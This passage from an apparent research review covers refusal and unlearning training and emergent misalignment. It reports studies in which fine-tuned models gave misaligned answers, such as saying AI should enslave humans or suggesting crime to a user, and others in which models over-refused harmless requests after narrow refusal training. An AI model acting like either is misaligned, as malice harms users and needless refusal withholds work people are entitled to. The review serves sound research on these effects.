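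No single kind of retain question was essential. Leaving out the same-form questions did the most harm, but lowered overall retention by only two points, mostly on related subjects. Leaving out the shared-word questions didn't hurt performance on shared-word questions. Peleg and colleagues suggest that the questions about the shuttle's other flights, which also contain "Challenger", may have had the same effect. They never removed those closest questions on their own, so the evidence that these questions matter most comes from comparing the narrow and full data, which differ in other ways too.

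The order of the data made a difference of similar size. Peleg and colleagues normally train on each retain question with a forget question of the same form, so that the model can't use the form as a cue. Without this pairing, JensUn++'s overall retention fell from 50.5% to 48.0%. For four other methods, forgetting was weaker without the pairing, and retention showed no clear trend.

Teaching the model to refuse immediately after the question also failed to suppress some of the facts it was meant to withhold. Peleg and colleagues therefore trained it to break off and refuse partway through an answer. Without this training, the model still revealed 48% of those facts under some wording, even though its training loss was close to zero.

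Some of the damage to neighbours doesn't look like refusal. The narrowly trained version of the older JensUn often started its replies to harmless questions with "No", apparently a remnant of "No idea". A count of refusals would miss most of these replies. The original model correctly named HMS Challenger as the ship that gave Challenger Deep its name, but the JensUn model replied, "No name, it was named after the lowest point in the ocean." It started its replies with this "No" for six of ten questions containing "Challenger", but for only two when the researchers wrote the word without a capital letter.

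With the full data, the approach still worked when the researchers removed four topics one after another, including Steve Jobs's medical history. JensUn++ cut the share of facts revealed from 95% to 3%, and overall retention fell from 53.2% to 51.6%. Retention again fell most for the closest neighbours, from 44.0% to 38.7%.

### Forgetting and refusing as separate goals

A model that declines to name someone may still have the name stored in its weights. This matters to a person who wants their data deleted, though it hardly matters for a bank's assistant. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train forgetting and refusal separately. They worked with models that answer questions about images, using invented people with photographs and biographies.

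The test for hidden knowledge made the model choose one of four answers, with no option to decline. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 64.2% of the time before unlearning, against 25% for guessing. When it was only instructed to reply "I don't know", it refused every ordinary question but still chose correctly 43.3% of the time when forced. This shows that refusal can hide knowledge, but not that refusal training leaves knowledge in place, because an instruction doesn't change the weights.

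Their training method has three parts. One lowers the probability of the words that carry the answer, such as a person's name, and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. Another teaches refusal by having the model imitate a frozen copy of itself that has instructions to say it doesn't know the person. The last part uses retain questions, four for every forget question, and has the model imitate a frozen copy that has the correct answer. The researchers removed each part in turn:

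| Version | Correct when forced to choose (%) | Quality of refusals (out of 5) | Retain questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 15.8 | 4.42 | 1.2 |
| No forgetting part | 50.0 | 4.10 | 0.5 |
| No refusal part | 58.3 | 1.09 | 0.0 |
| No retain part | 8.3 | 5.00 | 100.0 |

Refusal training alone produced good refusals but left much of the knowledge accessible, which supports training both. Forgetting training alone removed even less of the knowledge. The two goals may be separate, but in this experiment the model needed both kinds of training to reach a low forced-choice score. The full method scored 15.8%, which is below chance and could reveal the correct answer by elimination, but the score rose to 27.7% when the researchers averaged over different orders of the options.

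The forgetting also only partly carried over to new versions of the questions. With reworded questions and altered photographs, the fully trained model still chose correctly 40.0% of the time, compared with 60.8% before unlearning.

In the last row, the model trained without retain data refused every question about the people it should have remembered, a collapse like the one from refusal-only training. The full method's 1.2% was measured on people in the retain training data, so it has the same weakness as Singh and colleagues' 4.2%. On real celebrities, who weren't in the unlearning data, accuracy fell slightly, from 80.6% to 78.2%.

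Singh and colleagues found some evidence that training on refusals can do more than hide an answer. They fine-tuned a JensUn model on unrelated data, which often brings back suppressed knowledge, but the model then answered only 3% of the forget questions. However, their questions were open-ended, and forced-choice questions might have revealed more knowledge.

### Keeping a product to its allowed tasks

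In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform only certain tasks and refuse all others, which they call scoping. They trained each model on an accept set of requests with ordinary answers and a reject set of requests with the reply "I cannot answer that", normally 2,048 of each. They tested the model on new requests of both kinds and on kinds of task found in neither set. In both training and testing, a system prompt named the allowed tasks and told the model to refuse everything else.

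They compared several methods on top of that prompt:

- Supervised fine-tuning on the two sets.
- Preference training, which teaches the model to favour the answer over the refusal for allowed requests and the refusal over the answer for the rest.
- A separate classifier that reads the model's internal activations and decides whether to let it answer.
- Circuit Breakers, a method from safety research that holds the activations for allowed requests steady and pushes those for rejected requests away from their usual values. The model often responds to rejected requests with broken, repetitive text, which the researchers count as a rejection.

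Each cell in the table gives the percentage of requests that Mistral-7B rejected, first for allowed tasks, then for forbidden tasks from the reject set, then for forbidden tasks that were new to it. A perfect result is 0 / 100 / 100. In the middle column, the model was allowed to do six kinds of language task, such as summarizing and story writing, and the reject set contained maths problems and program execution. The right-hand column swaps the two sets.

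| Method | Language tasks allowed | Maths and programs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10 / 70 / 42 | 16 / 33 / 28 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 / 95 / 28 | 0 / 99 / 52 |
| Preference training | 1 / 100 / 54 | 1 / 100 / 78 |
| Circuit Breakers | 10 / 100 / 79 | 16 / 100 / 96 |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7 / 100 / 54 | 26 / 100 / 64 |
| Classifier | 19 / 100 / 91 | 4 / 93 in new tasks, 100 in known ones |

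Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reject what was in the reject set and little else. With language tasks allowed, it rejected only 28% of new forbidden requests, fewer than the untrained model with the same system prompt. The accept set contained thousands of varied requests to answer, and the model could fit the reject set by learning to recognise maths and code. Kasliwal and colleagues' refusal-only models, trained on refusals in one category, had learned to refuse outside it as well, because their data contained no examples of requests to answer.

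Yunis and colleagues found that refusal became broader when they included more kinds of task in the reject set while keeping its total at 2,048 examples. Circuit Breakers did relatively better than supervised fine-tuning when the set had little variety, but fine-tuning became much stronger as variety increased. Most methods also worked with as few as 128 examples. A bank would therefore gain more from training on a few refusals on each of many subjects than on thousands about football.

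Many errors on allowed requests came from the system prompt, not the training. With the prompt alone, the model wrongly rejected 10% of allowed language tasks and 16% of allowed maths and programming tasks. Circuit Breakers left those rates unchanged, as expected of a method that preserves the model's existing behaviour on allowed requests. Supervised fine-tuning cut them to 1% and 0%, because its accept set taught the model to answer. But adding Circuit Breakers after fine-tuning raised the rate for maths and programming to 26%, which surprised the researchers.

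The near-zero error rates would probably be higher in a real product. The test requests came from the same task collections as the training requests and shared much of their format, whereas a bank's customers might mix a permitted question with an unusual one or describe their problem vaguely. The researchers also detected refusals mainly by looking for words such as "cannot" in the first 30 characters of each reply, so they would count an evasive reply to an allowed request as an answer.

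Yunis and colleagues also tried a narrower boundary, allowing the model to summarize news but not other texts. Most methods worked when the reject set included other kinds of summary, but supervised fine-tuning did poorly without them. Similarly, a model trained with JensUn++ had refused questions about the shuttle's first flight when its training included no related questions to answer.

### Steering a model away from politics

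A developer can also make a model refuse without training it. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha s v$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector at one layer, $v$ is a direction that separates refused prompts from answered ones, $s$ is a scale for that layer and $\alpha$ is the strength the developer chooses. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) computed such directions for Qwen3-Next-80B, a Chinese reasoning model that refuses many questions about Chinese politics. It compared the model's activations on politically sensitive prompts with those on a broad mixture of other prompts, including maths, code and conversation.

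They then used the vector to make the model refuse questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's health service is collapsing. Without steering, the model refused 25% of these. Their judge counted deflections and omissions as well as outright refusals. Moderate steering raised the rate to nearly 50% with minimal effect on 100 general prompts, and stronger steering raised it to 72% with a modest increase in general refusals. When they tried to reach 100%, the model refused most general prompts too.

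The formula suggests that this happens because the method adds the same vector whatever the prompt is about, so it can only separate prompts by their starting scores. Suppose a model refuses when a prompt scores above 1 along the direction. If a typical political question starts at 0.8 and a recipe request at 0.2, adding 0.3 blocks only the political question. But some political questions will resemble harmless prompts and start at, say, 0.15. Blocking those requires adding more than 0.85, which also blocks the recipe request.

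García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest a more carefully chosen set of prompts, or a gate that turns steering on only when a prompt appears to be about the target topic. A gate would let a developer steer at full strength on political questions without affecting answers about recipes, but the model would almost certainly refuse any harmless question that the gate misclassified as political.

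## Emergent misalignment and the effect of removing refusals in one domain

In emergent misalignment, the result that prompted the forum question about refusal training, fine-tuning brings out behaviour that appears nowhere in the training data. By contrast, a model that learns to decline legal questions and then also declines recipes is extending the behaviour it was trained on to another topic.

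### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that never mentioned security. Every response was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests.

The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model judged the answers and filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others recommended violence. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

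The 20% figure is probably high. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers chose the eight questions because they brought out interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions registered in advance.

Two control models with nearly the same training didn't become misaligned in this way. One was trained on secure code for similar requests, and the other on the same insecure code, but with users asking for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. Secretly adding a flaw to someone's program looks malicious, but adding one looks helpful if the user asked for it.

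A *Nature* referee doubted this reading in the published *Peer Review File*, arguing that a phrase about education may simply be a strong cue that overrides the broader habit, without the model perceiving anyone's intent. The controls can't fully separate these explanations, because the added phrase changes both the apparent intent and the wording.

Another dataset contained number sequences instead of code or advice. Betley and colleagues had a model with "evil" instructions continue the sequences, then removed the instructions and trained GPT-4o on the results, which often included numbers like 666. This also produced misaligned answers, mostly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Similar formatting also strengthened the effect of training on insecure code.

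### How it differs from losing refusals

Betley and colleagues also tested a "jailbroken" model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It did so without becoming broadly misaligned. The insecure-code model usually still refused openly harmful requests, but gave malicious answers to innocent ones. A jailbroken model might explain how to rob a bank when asked, whereas in OpenAI's version of the experiment, a model fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who only wanted money quickly.

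The same referee found the main result unsurprising because earlier work had identified a single direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. If one mechanism handles all refusals, narrow data can weaken them everywhere. The researchers replied that they weren't studying lost refusals, and results from the jailbroken model support this. Weaker refusals don't explain why a model would suggest a crime in response to a harmless question.

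The referee's argument works much better for refusals. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq and colleagues (2026) found that weakening refusals in one domain also weakened them in some others, and that retained examples restored them. Kasliwal and colleagues found that strengthening refusals of one kind of harm also strengthened refusals of the rest. Neither result requires the model to take on a new character.

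### Why training might favour the broad solution

A model could fit the insecure-code data by learning only to write flawed code, but it often learns something closer to "be harmful". In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why by training models on bad medical advice. Ordinary training led to broad misalignment, but adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects produced a model that was harmful only about medicine. They could then compare the two solutions to the same task.

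One comparison concerned efficiency, or how far a weight change of a given size reduces the training loss. Write $\theta_0$ for the original weights, $d$ for the change that training made and $c$ for a chosen size. The quantity is then

$$L\!\left(\theta_0 + c\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}\right)$$

and a lower value at the same $c$ means a more efficient solution. The general solution had the lower loss. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes this result as consistent. Efficiency matters because training proceeds by small steps and tends to reach solutions that need only a small change first.

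To test stability, the researchers added random noise to each solution and found that the loss rose faster for the narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) lists a third property of the general solution: it has more influence on the pretraining distribution, meaning that it changes the model's predictions of ordinary text more. This suggests that the general solution uses a distinction the model already relied on.

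Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution without adding a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They hoped to find a run with similar or lower training loss and clearly better behaviour outside finance, but the differences they found shrank as they tested more answers. In most of their runs, across several models and datasets, misalignment increased as training loss fell.

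This is weak evidence for the account of Soligo and colleagues. Trying different learning rate schedules is a limited way to search for other solutions, and all the schedules used the same data.

### The overtraining reply

Schreiber and Goldstein think emergent misalignment mostly results from training for too long. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on secure and insecure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted only the difference between the insecure-code and secure-code versions of each model. This removes the effect of fine-tuning in general, as the neutral copy does in the definition of spillover.

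Two of the 12 models had a significant gap with both random seeds, and three more had one with only one seed. The table covers these five. A "safe" step is the last checkpoint in a 40-step run at which the gap wasn't significant. The last column shows how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had learned by then.

| Model | Gap with each seed | Last safe step | Skill learned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
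| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 / 4.42 | 8 / 8 | 93 / 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 / 1.21 | 24 / 12 | 97 / 75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) / 2.06 | – / 28 | – / 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) / 2.29 | – / 36 | – / 98.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) / 1.00 | – / 32 | – / 100 |

In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided a detectable gap and kept at least 90% of the skill. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't let customers stop at a chosen step, so the researchers instead cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

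"Two of 12" probably understates how common the effect is. In the table, Llama's gap of 0.99 counted as no effect, while Qwen3-235B's 1.02 counted as a strong one. The label "safe" can also understate the effect, since a gap can be real but too small for the test to detect.

Early stopping also failed when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned on the same benchmark, on average 38.6% of the way through training, and no stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of task performance. They attribute the difference from insecure code to subject matter, because reckless medical advice is closer to the benchmark's questions about harm and safety.

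Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would help. In their runs on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the secure and insecure versions began to differ in alignment after about 40 steps, and the coding task kept improving after that. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because a model can master the task by one measure, writing insecure code nearly every time, while its training loss is still falling. This would also reconcile early stopping with the link that Zhang and colleagues found between loss and misalignment.

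Another reply, from *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that narrow fine-tuning makes models forget earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more. But Betley and colleagues also produced misalignment in a base model, which had no safety training.

Forgetting can't explain the spread of refusals in any case. A model that was merely losing its assistant training would probably refuse less.

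### Measuring refusals and lost ability alongside misalignment

A fine-tuned model can give a bad answer because it has become malicious, stopped refusing, or become less capable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that reports these changes separately. It has 3,202 test items for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dangerous content. The results exclude items on the same subject as the training data.

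For each behaviour, the benchmark compares the rate before fine-tuning, $r$, with the rate afterwards, $r'$:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, because it is half of the largest possible rise, while a rise from 0% to 20% gives only 0.2. This difference matters most for deception, where the original models already had rates of 46% to 70%.

The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. The table shows averages over the datasets, with the last three columns in percentage points.

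| Model | Misalignment shift (Δ) | Ability | Coherence | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
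| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Refusals changed little on average, and not always in the same direction. Misalignment shifted by almost the same amount in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, but one refused slightly more often afterwards and the other slightly less. This is consistent with Betley and colleagues' claim that emergent misalignment isn't mainly a loss of refusals. Ministral's score is harder to interpret because the model also became less capable.

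The averages could still hide larger changes because they combine refusals of dangerous requests with refusals of factual questions, so a rise in one could cancel a fall in the other. On dangerous requests, the benchmark counts a refusal as good behaviour, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would look better aligned. On factual questions, the benchmark excludes refusals from the misalignment rate. Anyone using EMERGE to study abstention training would need the separate refusal rates and a set of harmless requests.

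Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between misalignment and model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models. The largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects from insecure code only above 200 billion. Results also depend on the questions used. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the eight models scored an average of zero on Betley and colleagues' questions, but EMERGE detected an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

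### Is caution as simple a solution as harm?

Refusals would spread the way misalignment does only if "be cautious" were easier to learn than "decline legal questions". Most of the refusal-only models of Kasliwal and colleagues learned to refuse far beyond the trained category, which is consistent with this. But their data never penalized a refusal, so the results don't show that the broad habit was more efficient or more stable. A direct test would repeat the measurements of Soligo and colleagues on one model that refuses only legal questions and one that refuses nearly everything.

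Indirect evidence from training mixtures suggests that refusal spreads more easily than misalignment, but to prompts more like the training examples. According to the researchers' replies in the *Peer Review File*, insecure code mixed with good examples had to make up 75% of the training data to cause misalignment, and bad medical advice had to make up 25%. In the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, safety examples had visible side effects when they made up only 9% of the training data, although the prompts that revealed these effects were chosen to sound dangerous.

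Misalignment from insecure code appeared late in Schreiber and Goldstein's training runs, whereas the side effects of refusal training appeared early in the experiments of Lu and colleagues and of Singh and colleagues. Both sets of experiments also trained on examples the model should answer, which can correct an early excess of refusals. Stopping such a run early could therefore make over-refusal worse. If the training data contained only refusals, nothing would correct the excess, and stopping early might help.

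A model can become more cautious without any change to its weights. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed up to 20 examples of refusals in a conversation and then gave the model an ordinary task. Llama-3.1-8B refused 0.0% of these tasks with no examples, 9.2% with five and 14.8% with 20. Qwen3-30B-A3B refused at most 0.8%. By contrast, examples of insecure code in a conversation produced no misalignment, though Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which examples of bad medical and security advice produced it in 2% to 17% of cases.

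This is direct evidence that refusals spread to ordinary requests, at least in some models, but it doesn't show why. A model might infer that it's playing a very cautious assistant, or it might continue the pattern of the conversation.

### Does refusal data imply a character?

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment through personas. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. A malicious character best fits an assistant that gives a user sabotaged code, and such a character would behave badly elsewhere too.

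OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) found evidence for this in GPT-4o's activations. The researchers split the activations into thousands of features and found one whose activity rose sharply after training on incorrect answers. In ordinary text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced them. Further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code to 0%.

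Harmless training data can also have this effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes didn't have this effect. The odd tastes may have suggested a certain kind of character to the model, and a long series of refusals might do the same.

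The character a refusal would suggest depends on the request. Almost any decent assistant would decline to help build a bomb, so that refusal implies nothing new about the assistant's character. Declining to list "three terms defining a court verdict" fits an assistant that is timid or bound by strict rules. If the persona account is right, unreasonable refusals should spread further than reasonable ones. This roughly matches the results for Gemma-3-4B, which over-refused most after training on legal opinions and least after training on hate. But those results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the model had more to learn from the legal data.

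Other evidence counts against explaining the spillover by a change in the model's character. In *Refuse without Refusal*, the opening "Thank you for asking!" increased false refusals nearly as much as an apology did, though it suggests no particular caution. Lu and colleagues' explanation, that refusals spread between prompts the model represents similarly, doesn't require a persona either.

Researchers could adapt the control with requested insecure code to refusals. They would train two models on the same legal refusals, one with a system prompt explaining that a regulator bars the product from giving legal opinions and the other with an irrelevant prompt of the same length. Each model would keep its prompt during the tests. If the refusals spread because of the character they imply, the model with the explanation should refuse far fewer recipe requests than the other.

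The jailbroken model is probably a better guide to abstention training than the insecure-code model. Its training made it refuse less readily, and the effects were mostly limited to refusals. Training a model to refuse more does the reverse, and the known side effects are mostly additional refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found a wider loss of ability in one order of training, but only after two rounds of fine-tuning, so it only suggests that safety refusals suppress answering in general. Hunter and colleagues tested for wider effects more directly by measuring 24 traits.

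### Concept ablation

Some methods for preventing emergent misalignment might also limit over-refusal. In concept ablation fine-tuning, developers find directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept and remove them during training. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, at right angles to one another and of length one, each activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h$$

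Since the model can't use the concept while it learns, it has to fit the data in some other way. After training, developers stop removing the directions. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Casademunt and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold this way. The method worked on both models they tried, but someone had to interpret each model's internal features by hand.

Those tests concerned misalignment, not refusals. If a developer used the method to remove everything related to refusing, the model would also find it harder to learn the refusals it needs. The developer would instead have to find a direction for general caution that is separate from the one for declining legal questions, and the two may overlap too much for that.

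### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting keeps the training examples unchanged but adds a system prompt that requests the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure-code examples, trained GPT-4.1 on them, then removed the prompt for testing. The model still wrote insecure code but was much less misaligned elsewhere. The same prompt also worked for odd tastes and for a dataset about cheating on tasks. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the method cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%.

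Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the training responses less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model as a whole. With the ordinary training loss, a prompt that raises the probability of the next word from 0.01 to 0.95 reduces the summed absolute gradient on the logits (the model's raw scores) from 1.98 to 0.1. The prompt's content also matters, since a prompt that described the subtle errors in the code worked but a similar one that omitted them didn't.

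For abstention training, the prompt might be "You are an overcautious assistant who refuses everything". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites evidence that the method works better when the prompt brings out the trait strongly. It also found that prompts for harmful traits often fail to do this, perhaps because the original model refuses to act them out. Models easily follow instructions to refuse, so abstention training shouldn't have this problem.

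Inoculation might also remove the refusals the developer wants. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish". Without the prompt, the model answered in English and often still used capitals, so inoculation had removed the behaviour named in the prompt. It probably did not remove insecure coding because the prompt in that case named malice, a different trait. Refusing legal questions and refusing everything may be too similar to separate. Inoculated traits can also return under other system prompts, and Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning.

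A related method has at least been tested on refusals. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) uses a special token to control access to knowledge that could help or harm, such as hazardous biology. The researchers compared a Qwen2.5-14B model trained this way with one given ordinary refusal training. Before the comparison, both received an extra round of refusal training on attempts to trick them. On questions about hazardous biology without the token, the token-trained model scored 1.3% and the ordinary refusal model 0.6%. With the token, they scored 43.6% and 0.5% respectively. On a virology exam with the token, they scored 40.4% and 3.6%.

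The token therefore kept knowledge available to approved users through training that might have taught the model to refuse them too. In a separate set of 15 runs, models that answered more accurately with the token also refused more selectively. But users without the token don't benefit, so the method doesn't stop a public chatbot from declining harmless questions.

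## Measuring how 24 traits affect one another

Studies of abstention training mostly count refusals and wrong answers, so they would not show whether the training also made a model ruder or more attached to rules. Hunter and colleagues looked for side effects across 24 traits at once. None of the traits is a general tendency to abstain, but three are closely related to it: certainty, willingness to help with harmful requests, and strict adherence to procedure.

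### Raising one trait at a time

The other traits include narcissism, agreeableness, cooperation, power-seeking and claiming to be sentient. For each trait, the researchers assembled 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions. A language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote two answers to each question, one showing the trait strongly and one showing it weakly.

They then tried to raise each trait in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of the same model from before its assistant training, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They used four methods, though only Qwen3.5-9B went through all of them:

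- A system prompt that asks for the trait.
- Eight example answers in the conversation.
- Supervised fine-tuning on the 50 answers that show the trait strongly.
- Reinforcement learning, with a judge's score for the trait as the reward.

The supervised runs were short. The Qwen models trained on each answer once, which took about seven updates. Nemotron needed three passes because one had no measurable effect. After each run, the researchers measured all 24 traits. The results form a grid for each model and method, with a row for each trait the researchers raised and a column for each trait measured.

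### The spillover score

Another language model, GPT-5.6-luna, judged the replies. It first checked whether each reply gave any evidence about the trait. The researchers dropped replies that didn't, and the model scored the rest from 0 to 100.

Raw scores make changes near the ends of the scale look too small. A model that already scores 95 can gain at most five points, however strongly the training affects it. The researchers therefore used a logit scale, which turns a score $p$ (as a fraction of 100) into $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 60 counts as 0.41 and a rise from 90 to 95 as 0.75. The spillover from trait $A$ to trait $B$ is then

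$$S_{M,E}(A \to B) = z_B(M_{E,A}) - z_B(M)$$

where $M$ is the original model, $M_{E,A}$ is the same model after method $E$ has raised trait $A$, and $z_B$ is the score for trait $B$ on a standardized version of the logit scale. When $A$ and $B$ are the same trait, the formula gives the intended effect. Because of the standardizing, a spillover of 0.84 doesn't translate directly into percentage points.

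The scores depend on a single main judge. A second model, Claude Haiku 5.5, rescored 1,200 replies, and its scores correlated with the main judge's at 0.92 overall and between 0.69 and 0.95 for individual traits. Comparison with human judgement was limited to spot checks.

The judge's first step could also hide reticence. If a model answers a question about a risky investment with "I can't advise on that", the reply may contain no evidence about the model's attitude to risk, and so drop out of the data. A model that evaded many questions could then be scored only on the ones it answered.

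### How far the changes spread

Across 237 successful runs, the average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the intended trait (median ratio 0.27). The side effects were larger than the intended effect in only three runs. Stronger training effects tended to bring larger side effects.

The one-quarter figure probably overstates how much one trait affects another. It averages the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction, so random errors add to it instead of cancelling out. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on data with no particular target shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did. Some traits also overlap. A model that becomes more narcissistic and also claims to be superintelligent has hardly generalized to a new domain, but this counts the same in the score as a link between two unrelated traits.

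The reference answers also carry cues of traits other than the intended one. A confident answer, for instance, is often blunt. The researchers scored each answer on all the other traits and removed or rewrote questions that brought out several traits at once, but they acknowledge that no answer expresses only one.

An average of a quarter may not predict refusals well. Some of Kasliwal and colleagues' refusal-only models refused harmless prompts almost as often as prompts from the trained category. But these models were trained for much longer, with stock phrases that fit any request equally well.

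### Predicting the side effects

The researchers tested several ways to predict the side effects of supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the measured spillover, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

| Prediction based on | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
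| The average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data with no particular target | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in humans | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, from $B$ to $A$ | 0.18 |

The best predictor was the effect of the same training on other models. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models organize traits in the same way, because they trained on the same answers and could have picked up the same accidental cues. The distinction matters less for a developer with a fixed dataset, because training a cheap model on it first should still give a fair idea of which traits will move. It wouldn't reliably show how far, since a rank correlation ignores the size of the effects, and over-refusal after identical refusal training varied enormously between models.

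Testing with a system prompt takes even less effort, but it doesn't always work. System prompts didn't make Qwen3.5-9B or Nemotron sufficiently more willing to help with harm, so the researchers excluded those runs. Supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples did raise this trait.

Supervised and reinforcement learning produced different side effects when training the same trait. With reinforcement learning, the effect of training trait $A$ on trait $B$ had a correlation of 0.56 with the effect of training $B$ on $A$, compared with 0.18 for supervised training. One possible reason is that supervised training teaches the model to copy everything about the example answers, including their style, while reinforcement learning rewards the model only for the judge's score on the trait.

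An earlier experiment by Hunter and colleagues supports this explanation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary answers from three other models. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini. For Nemotron-120B the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance. An assistant trained on refusals and answers from a more cautious model might therefore pick up some of that model's general caution, even if the refusals are well chosen.

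The researchers also checked whether traits moved in groups. Among 19 of the traits, the same three groups appeared in all three models:

- Power-seeking, with narcissism and sycophancy.
- Caring and agreeableness, as opposed to punitiveness and spite.
- Honesty and humility, with cooperation and rule-based ethics.

They conclude that the persona account of fine-tuning is broadly right but far from complete, partly because it doesn't explain why the training method changes the side effects. The analysis left out certainty, harmful compliance and adherence to procedure, so it doesn't show whether there is a cautious character that a model could slip into.

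### The traits closest to reticence

The certainty trait runs from hedging at the low end to overconfidence at the high end. Raising it lowered agreeableness by 2.2 on average across the models, one of the largest side effects reported in the paper's text. The correlations between human traits had predicted almost no change. The bluntness of confident answers may explain much of the drop.

Despite its name, a high score on the "harm-refusal" trait means that the model complies with requests to harm, sabotage or retaliate against a particular person or group. Training on spitefulness unsurprisingly raised this score by 1.2, but training on cooperation also raised it, by 0.84. Cooperation training also made the models less agreeable and less caring towards users, by 0.52 each.

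The correlations between human traits were almost useless for predicting how adherence to procedure would change (0.18).

The main runs therefore pushed certainty and harmful compliance in the opposite direction from abstention training. Hunter and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train the low end of seven traits, but the paper's text doesn't name them, so readers can't tell from it whether any model learned to hedge or to refuse harmful requests, or what else would have changed if one did.

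Reversing the published results for one trait would be a risky way to predict the effects of training on its opposite. An earlier version of the experiment compared how training on 24 traits changed a model's internal activations. All 276 pairs of changes pointed partly in the same direction, even when the traits seemed to be opposites. A model trained to hedge might become more agreeable, but the result of training for certainty doesn't establish that.

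### Drift

The shared direction suggests that fine-tuning changes a model in some ways whatever the target. Hunter and colleagues call this drift and measure it as the average spillover onto a trait from training on all the others:

$$\text{drift}(B) = \text{mean}_{A \neq B}\; S(A \to B)$$

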